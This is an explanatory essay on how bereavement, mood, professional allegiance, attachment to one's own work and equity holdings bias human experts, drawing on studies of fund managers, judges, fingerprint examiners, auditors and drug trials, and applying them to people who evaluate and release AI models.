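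The closeness of the relative mattered a great deal. Profitability fell most after the death of a child, and next most after the death of a spouse. When a child under 16 died, it fell by 2.4 points, though there were only 68 such cases. After a mother-in-law's death it rose slightly, which could easily be chance. Grief would produce this pattern, but so could the time people spend with their families, which is greater after losing a child than after losing a mother-in-law. Bennedsen and colleagues describe performance as ability multiplied by effort and interpret the fall as reduced effort or attention, which their data cannot separate from grief.

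The Danish results also make the American ones harder to interpret. Most of the Danish effect came from the deaths of spouses and children, but the American study covered only the deaths of parents. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the companies differ in size and the studies measure profit differently, but the American estimate for parents looks large by comparison.

The published version of the Danish paper, *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez‐González and Wolfenzon, 2020), examined chief executives' own stays in hospital instead of deaths in their families. It found that these stays affected profitability and investment, while stays by other senior executives did not have similar effects. A company can therefore suffer when its chief executive is away, even without a bereavement, though a chief executive in hospital may also be frightened or in pain.

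The evidence that bereavement changes managers' decisions is fairly good. The idea that emotion is the main reason is plausible but unproven, because none of these researchers measured what the managers felt.

### Judges after a football defeat

*Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles* (Eren and Mocan, 2018) examined all juvenile court decisions in a US state between 1996 and 2012. Judges gave longer sentences in the week after a prominent local college football team unexpectedly lost. Unexpected wins made no difference, and neither did losses in games that forecasters had expected to be close. Because a disappointing football result takes up no working time, the study helps separate the effects of emotion from those of absence.

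In Eren and Mocan's working paper, an unexpected loss by Louisiana State University's football team added about 35 days, or roughly 7%, to the average juvenile sentence of 513 days in Louisiana, according to ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds*. The sample had 8,200 sentences from 207 judges, according to Above the Law, a legal news site. Eren and Mocan reported that judges with undergraduate degrees from the university accounted for the effect. This makes emotion a much more likely cause than, say, court schedules on football weekends, which would affect every judge.

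A trivial disappointment seems to have influenced these trained professionals, even though their decisions had serious consequences. High stakes may therefore not cancel out passing moods, although the film clips in the large online experiment did not change people's gambles. However, one team plays only about a dozen games a season, so the result depends on a limited number of upsets.

It is hard to tell which way the effect would push decisions about AI. Judges could be giving longer sentences because they are irritated or because they want more strongly to avoid the risk of reoffending, and these motives could lead an executive at an AI company to opposite decisions about releasing a model. Eren and Mocan also found that the extra time fell on Black defendants, so a bad mood may do the most harm where a judge already tends to treat some people worse. Someone reviewing AI work in a similar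 mood might be harsher only towards a team she already distrusted, and an average over all her decisions would understate the problem.

### What bereaved people report about concentration

People's own descriptions are the best available evidence here of what went wrong in their thinking, because investment returns and court sentences show only the outcome of a decision. *The Impact of Suicide Bereavement on Educational and Occupational Functioning* (Pitman, Putri and colleagues, 2018) analysed written answers from 460 students and staff at British universities and colleges who had lost a friend or relative to suicide. Half described harm to their education, and 36% to their work.

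Problems with concentration and motivation were more prominent than the emotional difficulties the researchers had expected to dominate. One student whose partner had died less than a year earlier could spend a whole day looking at a single page, and thought what he managed to write was poor. Others became more sensitive to criticism or had angry outbursts that made teamwork difficult. Some carried on normally for months and then broke down, by which time their teachers or employers no longer connected the problem with the death. Some people also became more determined to succeed.

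An evaluator with these difficulties could overlook a failed test and then react badly when a colleague pointed it out.

The survey cannot establish how common such difficulties are among professionals. The median respondent was 23 and had lost someone three years earlier, and people whose work had suffered may have been more willing to write about it. Suicide is also an especially distressing kind of loss. Pitman and colleagues cite one study that tested performance, in which people who had experienced a bereavement or illness in the family were less productive on a standardised task than people who had not. Other differences between the two groups could have contributed to this result.

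Shu and colleagues cite older research suggesting that a mildly sad mood can make people more analytical, and later research suggesting that intense sadness interferes with reasoning. This difference could explain why a sad film clip has so little effect while a recent death appears to have more.

### Applying this to a release decision

None of these studies followed people who build or test software, including AI systems. The closest finding is from Bennedsen and colleagues, who found suggestive evidence that performance fell more in fast-growing industries and in those that do research and development. AI companies belong to both groups, but the finding concerns profits, not technical judgement.

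If the results carry over, a grieving executive is more likely to become cautious than reckless, but caution could lead to opposite decisions when the industry is moving quickly. The bereaved fund managers became more like their peers, and an AI company that acted like its peers would release a model when its rivals were all releasing similar ones. The bereaved chief executives started fewer large projects, which would correspond to postponing a release or a training run.

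A reviewer who becomes stricter may not make safer decisions if she also becomes worse at telling safe models from unsafe ones. Her colleagues would see her rejecting more models and could easily think she was being thorough.

Colleagues may also be reluctant to challenge her. Liu and colleagues found that in the comparison companies, a chief executive whose return on equity was below the industry median was about 9 percentage points more likely to leave the following year. For bereaved chief executives, poor results made almost no difference to whether they left. The boards may have reasonably expected the problem to pass, or felt sorry for the executives. Sympathy is a decent reason to keep someone in a job, but their technical conclusions still need to be checked as carefully as usual.

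Sharing a decision may limit the damage, since tracking error and active share changed more at funds with a single manager than at funds run by a team. That protection is weaker where a chief executive has the final say. The fund managers' results stayed poor for about a year, so a short leave or brief delay might end long before the effect does.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular person. In the Danish data, the average fall in profitability after a relative's death was 0.7 points, but the median was only 0.15. Profitability barely fell at most companies and fell a lot at a smaller number. If an evaluator's father died last month, that is a reason to ask how she is coping and to have someone else read the same file, but it is not enough to conclude that her reading is wrong.

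## Experiments on experts and on attachment to one's own work

The records of bereaved fund managers and disappointed judges show that their decisions changed, but not how they interpreted the evidence. Experimenters can study this more directly by giving experts the same evidence twice, or by giving identical evidence to experts who think they work for opposite sides. They have also compared people's opinions of their own work with an outside measure. These experiments suggest that expertise only partly protects against bias.

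### Fingerprint examiners and their own old cases

A fingerprint examiner decides whether a mark from a crime scene came from the same finger as a suspect's print. The mark is often smudged or incomplete, so the decision can be difficult. After the Madrid train bombings of 2004, the FBI wrongly matched a mark to an innocent man, Brandon Mayfield.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2005) used this well-known mistake in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*. Five examiners had agreed to be tested without notice at some point in the next year. A colleague then showed each of them a pair of prints, said it was the pair the FBI had got wrong, and asked for an opinion based only on the prints. Each pair actually came from the examiner's own casework, and the examiner had called it a definite match five years earlier. Only one of the five called the prints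 a match again. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and the other said there was too little information to decide.

This experiment had no comparison group, so it could not show how often examiners change their minds anyway. Charlton's thesis *An Industrial Revolution for Fingerprint Science?* (2011) describes a second experiment that had one. Six examiners each received eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. For half of the pairs, the instructions included a hint that the earlier decision was wrong, for example that the suspect had confessed or had been in police custody at the time of the crime. The table shows how many decisions changed.

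| Examiner's earlier decision | With a contrary hint | Without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| Match | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Not a match | 0 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

In total, the examiners changed four decisions out of 24 with a hint and two out of 24 without one. Charlton treats this as a replication of the first experiment, but the difference is small. If the hints had no effect, at least four of the six changes would fall among the decisions with a hint about one time in three. That figure is rough, because one examiner made three of the six changes. The second experiment is therefore about as much evidence of noise as of bias.

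Noise is a poor explanation for the first experiment, though. Without a hint, the examiners in the second experiment changed two of their 12 decisions on difficult pairs. At that rate, the chance of at least four out of five examiners changing their minds is only about three in a thousand. The hint in the first experiment was also much stronger, which probably explains its larger effect.

No examiner in the second experiment changed a non-match to a match because of a hint. Examiners may want more evidence before declaring a match than before rejecting one. This fits what the researcher Tangen said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Dusting for Fingerprints*, that fingerprint expertise brings a real benefit and that experts' mistakes are more likely to free the guilty than to convict the innocent.

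Reporting that an AI model has a dangerous ability is similar to declaring a match. If evaluators behave like these examiners, a rumour that the test software was faulty could lead them to drop a correct alarm more easily than a rumour of danger could lead them to raise a false one. Wrongly dropping a match is the cautious mistake in a criminal court, but wrongly dropping an alarm at an AI company could put a dangerous model into use. The experiments did not test this analogy.

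A confession is evidence of guilt, but the court hears about it separately. If the confession has also influenced the examiners' fingerprint report, the court counts it twice. Similarly, an evaluator might score an ambiguous test as harmless because the previous model was harmless. Executives who then weigh her report alongside the previous model's record would count that record twice. Hiding the earlier result from her while she scores the test would prevent this.

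### Small samples and difficult cases

Eleven examiners is a very small sample. Charlton replies that researchers can rarely arrange secret tests of experts on their own old cases, and that comparing each examiner's decisions with his or her own earlier ones makes the data more informative. He also points out that the first result would matter even if many more examiners had resisted the hint. If another 45 had all stood by their decisions, four out of 50, or 8%, would still have changed theirs. This is a good answer to anyone who doubts that experts can be swayed, but it does not provide an estimate of how often that happens in ordinary work.

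The choice of cases also affects the result. Five of the six changes in the second experiment involved difficult pairs, so these findings should not be applied to clear-cut prints. The most important decisions at AI companies are often unclear too, as Anthropic found with its capability levels, so the experiment is more relevant to a disputed danger threshold than to a routine test that a model plainly passes.

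The effect of background information may also depend on the stage of the work. Charlton cites a 2007 study by Schiffer and Champod in which background information did not change how many details examiners recorded in a mark. A later study by Schiffer found that examiners were influenced at the evaluation stage, when they had both the background information and the suspect's print. By analogy, two AI evaluators might record the same model behaviour but, because of what each had heard beforehand, disagree about whether it amounts to a dangerous ability.

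Emotion can have a similar influence. In an earlier experiment by Dror and colleagues, students were more likely to match ambiguous fingerprints when the surrounding material was highly emotional, according to Charlton. Unlike participants in the lottery experiments, these students had to examine evidence. However, they were not experts, and they may have accepted weaker similarities as matches while remaining just as able to tell matching prints from non-matching ones.

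Expertise may create its own risks. *Cognitive Bias and Its Impact on Expert Witnesses and the Court* argues that experts work well because they filter information and use past experience to direct their attention, but that these habits can also make them miss something important. For example, an evaluator who has read hundreds of harmless logs knows where problems usually appear, so she may skim the other pages and miss a problem there.

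Charlton describes laboratory technicians who counted blood cells by eye and had learned that correct counts would fall within a certain range. When researchers introduced a more accurate photographic method, they discovered that the technicians had for years been reporting counts with impossibly little variation. He also cites a 1978 analysis of 140,000 observations in published research, which found that the errors tended to favour the hypothesis under study. Counting cells involves much less interpretation than deciding whether a model is concealing an ability.

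### Which side an expert works for

In American courts, the prosecution or the defence often asks a psychologist or psychiatrist to assess how dangerous an offender is. Experts on the two sides may disagree simply because lawyers look for experts who already favour their case. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* describes how the psychologist Daniel Murrie deceived a group of practising experts to rule out this explanation. He had attracted them partly by offering free training.

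For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. Big Think notes that all of them scored the same four files, using two well-researched instruments for assessing risk. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores.

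The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate the offender as riskier than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 times in 100. Induced fear produced a much smaller gap in the gambling experiments. The other differences between experts were smaller, and Murrie and colleagues conclude only that "some" experts showed allegiance.

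These experts used a standard scoring method, yet the two groups' scores still differed. AI companies' "holistic judgment" about whether a model has crossed a danger threshold probably leaves at least as much room for allegiance. An evaluator on a release team might read a file more generously than one on a red team, which tries to make the model misbehave, even if both have the same training and salary. Shares and bonuses could widen the gap. In court, the opposing expert may expose a one-sided assessment, but a company's internal review may not include anyone with the opposite allegiance.

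The experiment compared the two sides only with each other, so it cannot show which side moved further from an accurate score. It also involved only a short consultation with strangers. People who have worked at an AI company for years could feel much more loyalty, or their knowledge of the company could make them more critical of it.

### Overvaluing one's own work

Attachment to something one has made is different from allegiance to an employer. *The IKEA effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012) reports four studies of this attachment, in which people assembled storage boxes, folded origami or built Lego sets. Participants valued their own amateurish creations about as highly as experts' creations. In the box experiment, 52 people received either a finished box or one to assemble, and the builders were willing to pay 63% more, according to Coglode's *We'll pay disproportionately more for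 something we've helped create*.

Norton and colleagues also found that builders expected other people to share their high opinion of the boxes they had made. Builders could reasonably value a box for sentimental reasons, but they were wrong to expect others to value it as highly. The same mistake would be worrying in someone estimating how outsiders will judge the safeguards she has built.

The effect faded when people failed to finish the item, or built it and then destroyed it. NeoAcademic's *Unfolding the IKEA Effect* (2011) explains that the effect did not depend on personalising the product, since participants could not customise anything. It also cautions that the items were simple and that the result might not hold for complex work such as open-source software. An engineer on a large AI model contributes a small part of it over many months and receives regular criticism from colleagues.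 That could produce a stronger attachment than an hour spent assembling a flat-pack box, or a more realistic opinion of the work.

AI researchers overrate their own papers' chances of acceptance. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, received 9,034 papers in 2021 and accepted 25.8% of them. In *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) asked submitting authors to estimate their chances. The median estimate was 70%, even though they were told in the question that about 21% of submissions had been accepted over the previous four years.

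Rastogi and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of:

(*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the predicted probability, and *o* is 1 if the conference accepts the paper and 0 if it rejects it. A lower score is better. If a quarter of papers are accepted, someone who answers 25% for every paper scores about 0.19, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Male authors averaged 0.40 and female authors 0.44. The authors would therefore have scored better by giving the acceptance rate for every paper.

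Reviewers often disagree, so a rejection does not prove that a paper was poor. But that unpredictability should have led authors to give estimates closer to the overall acceptance rate, and it cannot explain why their average estimate was nearly three times too high. Authors gave estimates for only about 27% of author-paper pairs, but 27% of those estimates were for papers that were accepted, which suggests that the respondents' papers were typical.

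When authors ranked their own papers by scientific contribution, their rankings disagreed with the conference's decisions about a third of the time. Co-authors ranking the same papers disagreed with each other about as often. Authors are thus inconsistent in ranking their papers, as well as too optimistic about how well the papers will do. A co-author's second opinion would help more with the ranking than with the optimism, because the co-author is probably optimistic too.

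Reviewing other people's work may help a little. Authors whom the conference had invited to review made better predictions than other authors, but the more senior group who oversee reviewers did no better than ordinary reviewers. Rastogi and colleagues also describe an earlier survey at an engineering education conference, where 75% of authors rated their papers above the reviewers' average and academic rank made no difference to accuracy. That survey had only 60 responses, so it could easily have missed a small advantage for senior academics.

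These results are relevant to AI decisions because the surveyed authors were machine learning researchers. But they had nothing to lose by being optimistic in a confidential survey, and a failed paper hurts nobody. An engineer might be more careful when estimating whether a safeguard will hold.

### Escalation of commitment

People can also become attached to work that is going badly and keep investing in it because of what they have already put in. This is called escalation of commitment. Suppose a company has spent $80 million on a training run, needs another $20 million to finish it, and then gets worrying safety results. The $80 million is gone whether or not the company stops, so it should weigh only the remaining cost and the possible harm against the value of the finished model.

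In 1976, the psychologist Barry Staw examined whether people invest more in a disappointing choice when they made it themselves. *The psychology of project termination* describes his basic setup, in which someone chooses between alternatives and later has to make a further decision.

Attempts to replicate Staw's experiment have had mixed results. The entry *Knee-deep in the big muddy* in FORRT's replication database lists one that failed in 2021 and one with a mixed outcome in 2022. A preregistered test in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Personal responsibility may well increase escalation, but Staw's experiment alone is not firm evidence that it does.

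*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012), a meta-analysis of more than three decades of research on why people escalate their commitment to failing projects, found that a threat to the decision-maker's ego was one of the strongest causes. The people most at risk therefore seem to be those who would look foolish if the project stopped, and a successor would have less to defend. At an AI company, the person at risk could be an executive who has publicly promised a release date, or a researcher who argued for an unusual training method against her colleagues' advice.

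Not everyone who continues a troubled project is making this mistake. In *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, Desai and Chulkov write that escalation is common in business software projects and distinguish irrational escalation from rational escalation. In the example above, spending the last $20 million could be sensible if the company can fix the safety problem cheaply or needs the finished model to study the problem. An observer who sees only that the company continued cannot tell whether the decision was rational.

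Another weakness of most of this research, raised in *Early termination of failing projects*, is that the participants usually did not manage projects for a living. The paper proposes following decisions across a portfolio of projects over time. AI companies already have suitable records, since they start many small training experiments and stop some of them early. They could check whether the person who proposed an experiment tends to stop it later than someone else would.

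### METR's developer trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, which tested software developers' judgement of their own productivity. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and collected 246 real tasks that the developers already wanted to do. The developers first predicted how long each task would take with and without AI tools. The researchers then randomly chose whether the developers could use those tools for that task. Afterwards the developers recorded how long each task had taken, and at the end of the trial they estimated the overall effect of AI.

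The measure was:

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

The developers' forecasts implied that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. After finishing the trial, they thought it had taken the equivalent of 80 minutes, but the measured result was 119. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) calculates that tasks took about 56% longer than the developers had expected.

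The measured times came from the developers' own reports on each task. Those reports were apparently accurate enough to show a slowdown, but the developers misjudged how their speed with AI compared with their speed without it. People evaluating AI can likewise keep a good log and still draw the wrong overall conclusion from it.

The participants' attachment to their own work cannot be the whole explanation, because experts who did not take part were even more optimistic. Among them, 34 economists predicted a 39% reduction in time, and 54 machine learning specialists predicted 38%. A widely shared belief in AI tools could have influenced everyone.

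The slowdown result is now out of date. The developers in the first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and the confidence interval ranged from a 2% to a 39% increase in task time. METR (2026) published results in February from a second experiment with 57 developers. Among developers returning from the first trial, AI reduced task time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase.

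METR considers even these newer figures unreliable, and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. Some also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR believes developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but it cannot say by how much.

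### Self-reports after the trial

Better tools do not necessarily make people better at estimating how much the tools help. In a later METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. People may use AI for tasks that it speeds up but that were hardly worth doing before.

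METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Two cases are too few to generalise from. Most respondents came from sources such as GitHub and METR's own contacts, and about 2% of the people it emailed responded.

Other research shows a similar gap. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, finds that users and vendors report the largest gains and independent measurements show the smallest effects, with the highest and lowest figures about seventy percentage points apart. Those figures come from different people doing different work, so self-deception may not explain most of the gap. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), another review, warns against treating perceived productivity, observed behaviour and statistically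 tested effects as interchangeable.

An earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot may be a counterexample. Developers completed a simple standard task 56% faster but estimated a gain of only about 35%, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. The measured gain had a confidence interval from 21% to 89%, so their estimate may have been about right. People may judge AI's effect on their speed better for a short, self-contained task than for weeks of varied work on a large project.

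AI companies use this kind of self-report too. METR notes that the reports accompanying Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 included surveys of fewer than 20 people, and the report for Claude Mythos included a poll of 130. Such surveys could influence a judgement about whether a model is speeding up AI research to a dangerous degree. An evaluator who exaggerated the speedup would make the model look closer to that threshold, so her enthusiasm could favour caution. It would be more dangerous if it led her to overrate an AI tool she used to search for safety problems.

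METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers instead of individual workers. Managers see more people's output, but a manager who approved a large budget for AI tools also has an ego to protect.

### The bias blind spot

Experts often recognise bias in their profession but deny it in themselves, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. In Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the forensic psychologist Randy Otto described his colleagues' attitude as "it's a problem, but it's not a problem for me". After their experiment, Murrie and Boccaccini sent participants their scores so they could compare themselves with the others, but according to the article, the participants still did not see the problem. The article is a journalist's account and does not measure how common the blind spot is.

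The participants' reaction is understandable, because allegiance showed up as a difference between group averages and affected only some of the experts. Any expert who gave an unusually high score could attribute it to honest professional disagreement, and might be right. A single score does not show what the same person would have given while working for the other side.

Before the first fingerprint experiment, Charlton, who supervised a British police fingerprint laboratory, was so certain that examiners would stand by their decisions that he urged Dror not to waste his time, according to Pacific Standard's *Bias and the Big Fingerprint Dust-Up*. He later wrote a thesis about how vulnerable examiners are. The evidence that changed his mind was about his colleagues, and that is perhaps easier to accept than evidence about oneself.

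Knowing about a bias may sometimes help. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value from AI than any other group in its survey. METR tentatively thinks they had corrected for the errors seen in its earlier trial, though they could also have overcorrected or had work that AI helps with less. By contrast, the NeurIPS authors were given the acceptance rate in the question and still gave a median answer of 70%, and explicit instructions to ignore the background did not prevent bias among the fingerprint examiners. A specific finding about the quantity someone is estimating may be more useful than a general warning to be objective.

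An AI company will therefore learn little by asking an evaluator whether her attachment to a model has affected how she read a test. It could learn more by getting her consent in advance, then later showing her a transcript she has already read and telling her that a different team built the model. Companies have enough transcripts to run this test, but too few threshold decisions to test those the same way.

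## Conflicts of interest: pay, equity and professional allegiance

The forensic experts who leaned towards the side that seemed to have hired them had nothing obvious to gain from a high or low score. Many people who judge AI models do, because they own shares in the company that built the model. Experiments on bargaining and auditing suggest that a stake in the outcome affects even honest people's judgment, and that they underestimate how much.

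### How an interest changes an honest judgement

*Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments on self-serving bias, the tendency to think that whatever benefits oneself is fair. In one experiment, pairs of participants read testimony from a lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist was demanding $100,000 from a car driver. One person represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver. They guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and then tried to settle, knowing that delay would cost them both money.

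Some pairs learned which side they were on before they read the testimony, and others only afterwards. Pairs who knew before reading disagreed more about the likely award and about what was fair, and 28% of them failed to settle, compared with 6% of the others. Everyone knew their side by the time they negotiated, so the difference probably came from how they had read the evidence. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute the bias to selective evaluation of information. They also report that measures such as having people list the weaknesses of their own case can reduce it.

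An evaluator employed by an AI company always knows which side she is on before she sees the evidence. Even if she never has to argue for the company, she may still favor it. The participants who represented the motorcyclist were biased even in private guesses that they were paid to get right.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 experienced auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five hypothetical sets of accounts, chosen because the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

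The difference is modest, but its cause was also mild, since none of the auditors met a client or had to justify a decision to one. The auditors also had unusual reasons to be careful. They had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias". The cases had no agreed answer, so the experiment cannot show which group judged better.

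In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues tried to separate money from allegiance. They put 112 members of the public into groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients openly, then privately told the experimenters what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of an expert panel's figure of $14 million, which gave agents who had only been exaggerating for their clients a reason to stop. Sellers' agents still gave an average private valuation of $17.6 million, and buyers' agents $9.8 million.

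Pay made no clear difference to these private valuations. Some agents received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a good price, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. Agents on the flat fee gained nothing by favouring their clients, but their valuations leaned the same way as everyone else's. This suggests that having a client can be enough to bias someone. The result is weak evidence that money is harmless, though, because the 56 agents were split between two sides and three pay schemes, and the sums were only a few dollars.

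The agents knew their role had influenced them but badly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In a third experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% of all the agents' valuations were.

Harsher penalties would do little to reduce this kind of bias. Moore and colleagues point out that the law tends to treat bias as a choice, and that punishment is remote and uncertain while the client is familiar and close at hand. In an earlier paper, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues use the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals become compromised without realising how far it has gone. An AI company could threaten to dismiss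 any evaluator who slants a result, and this might deter the few who would do it knowingly, but the rest would not think the threat applied to them.

### Sponsored research in medicine

Medicine has the largest body of evidence on whether such interests affect real work. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a systematic review by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would.

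Cochrane rates the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It found no clear difference for harmful side effects, but that finding is based on only four papers. Its search for papers ended in 2015, so it provides little evidence about trials run under more recent rules.

The sponsored studies were no worse in design than the others by the usual checklists, and they were better at blinding (hiding from patients and doctors who is receiving which treatment). But their conclusions agreed less often with their own results. An outsider who checked only the methods would have missed this bias. Someone reviewing an AI company's test procedures could miss a similar bias if they don't compare the results with the summary.

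More recent trials show a similar association. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. But a trial is more likely to be cited if the treatment works, so both figures are probably higher than they would be for trials in general.

None of these comparisons rules out the innocent explanation that manufacturers may fund trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work. In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same antidepressants and antipsychotics under different funders. For example, Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded by Effexor's manufacturer, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials funded by others.

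Oostrom found that, across her whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer was involved in the trial, an increase of 0.17 standard deviations from a base of 0.35. She also found that companies test better drugs and choose weaker competitors to compare them with, but the estimate excludes both effects.

Most of the difference arose because trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published. It shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors had chosen doses, patients or trial lengths that favoured their drugs, though they could have made other choices that she couldn't observe. The difference was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before starting them. Other practices changed in the same period, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

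Most of the individual trials may have been sound, which is reassuring for AI evaluation. But a company could run 20 honest safety tests, write up only the 12 with comforting results in detail and still give a seriously misleading picture of its model. To detect this, reviewers would need a list of every test the company had started, including the ones it abandoned.

Repeating Oostrom's comparison for AI would require people with different interests to run the same test on the same model. This is possible in principle, since outside evaluators sometimes test models before release. The developer's staff usually have better access and more time, which a fair comparison would have to take into account.

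### Industry ties in AI research

Industry ties are common in AI research, but researchers have mostly counted them without testing whether they affect the findings. In *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, Bosten and Kleinberg (2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing. Nearly 28% had at least one author affiliated with a company, and in 2024 the share was more than one in three. They count any such affiliation as a conflict of interest and take no position on whether it does harm.

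Ethics research has even closer ties to industry. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) cites an earlier finding that 59% of papers in top journals on the ethics and social effects of AI had an author with financial ties to a large technology company.

Some evidence suggests that researchers with industry ties study different topics. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, compared 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release, and gave less attention to problems that appear in use, such as biased answers. Strauss and colleagues think commercial incentives are a large part of the reason, because research on harm from a product already on sale could hurt sales or invite lawsuits.

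But only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, finance and persuasion. Academics neglected these areas too, perhaps because they could not get the data. Companies may also be studying them without publishing the results.

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, found that 49% of 295 articles on social media in leading journals had recent ties to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. These ties were especially common in research on people who share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work. An emphasis on users' choices suits the platforms, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot prove that funding caused it. They did not test whether researchers with ties reached findings more favourable to the platforms than other researchers studying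 the same question.

In AI, the available evidence links industry ties to the topics researchers study. Whether those ties also predict findings is largely untested, though the medical results make it reasonable to expect some effect. Topics matter in their own right, because if a company's evaluators study biological weapons thoroughly and hardly look at manipulation, every report could be accurate while a serious danger goes unexamined. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, add that technology companies control the data others would need to fill such gaps and pay for much of the research.

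### Shares, vesting and exit agreements

A large part of pay at AI companies is equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was listed on a stock exchange at the time of the sales in the table, so employees could usually sell their equity only when the company organised a sale. The table combines figures from Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*, the German news report *OpenAI-Aktie* and The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*.

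| Staff share sale | Amount | Company valuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2024 | $1.5 billion | $157 billion |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $5–6 billion planned | about $350 billion |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | about $7 billion | $852 billion |

According to *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026), staff at the two companies had cashed out US$14 billion by June 2026. That total excludes OpenAI's August sale. OpenAI's valuation had grown more than fivefold in under two years, but each share gained less because the company issued new ones. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reported that trades between private investors in July implied a value of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic, but almost nobody was willing to sell.

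Suppose an evaluator holds $2 million of equity in a company, and her finding would delay a release and lower the company's value by 5%. Her report would cost her $100,000. In practice she could not predict the effect precisely, and one report might not change the price at all. But the experiments with agents suggest that her position can influence her even if she never calculates the loss.

Equity usually vests, meaning the employee earns it in instalments, often over four years. If the $2 million vests evenly over that time, someone who resigns after 18 months keeps $750,000 and loses $1.25 million. An employee who resigns in protest, or is dismissed for pressing an unwelcome finding, can therefore lose a lot of money. Anthropic's February sale was open only to people who had worked there for at least 12 months, so newer staff could not use it to reduce their exposure.

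Employees who sell shares have less money at stake in the next release, but in the weeks before the sale they have a strong reason to want the valuation to hold. Stock market listings have the same effects on a larger scale. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) with the US securities regulator on 26 October, and OpenAI had filed confidentially in June. Anthropic considered letting existing shareholders sell in the listing itself, with longer-than-usual lock-ups (periods when they may not sell) afterwards, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. During a lock-up, an evaluator would see her wealth rise and fall every day with news about the company's models, and she could not sell her shares.

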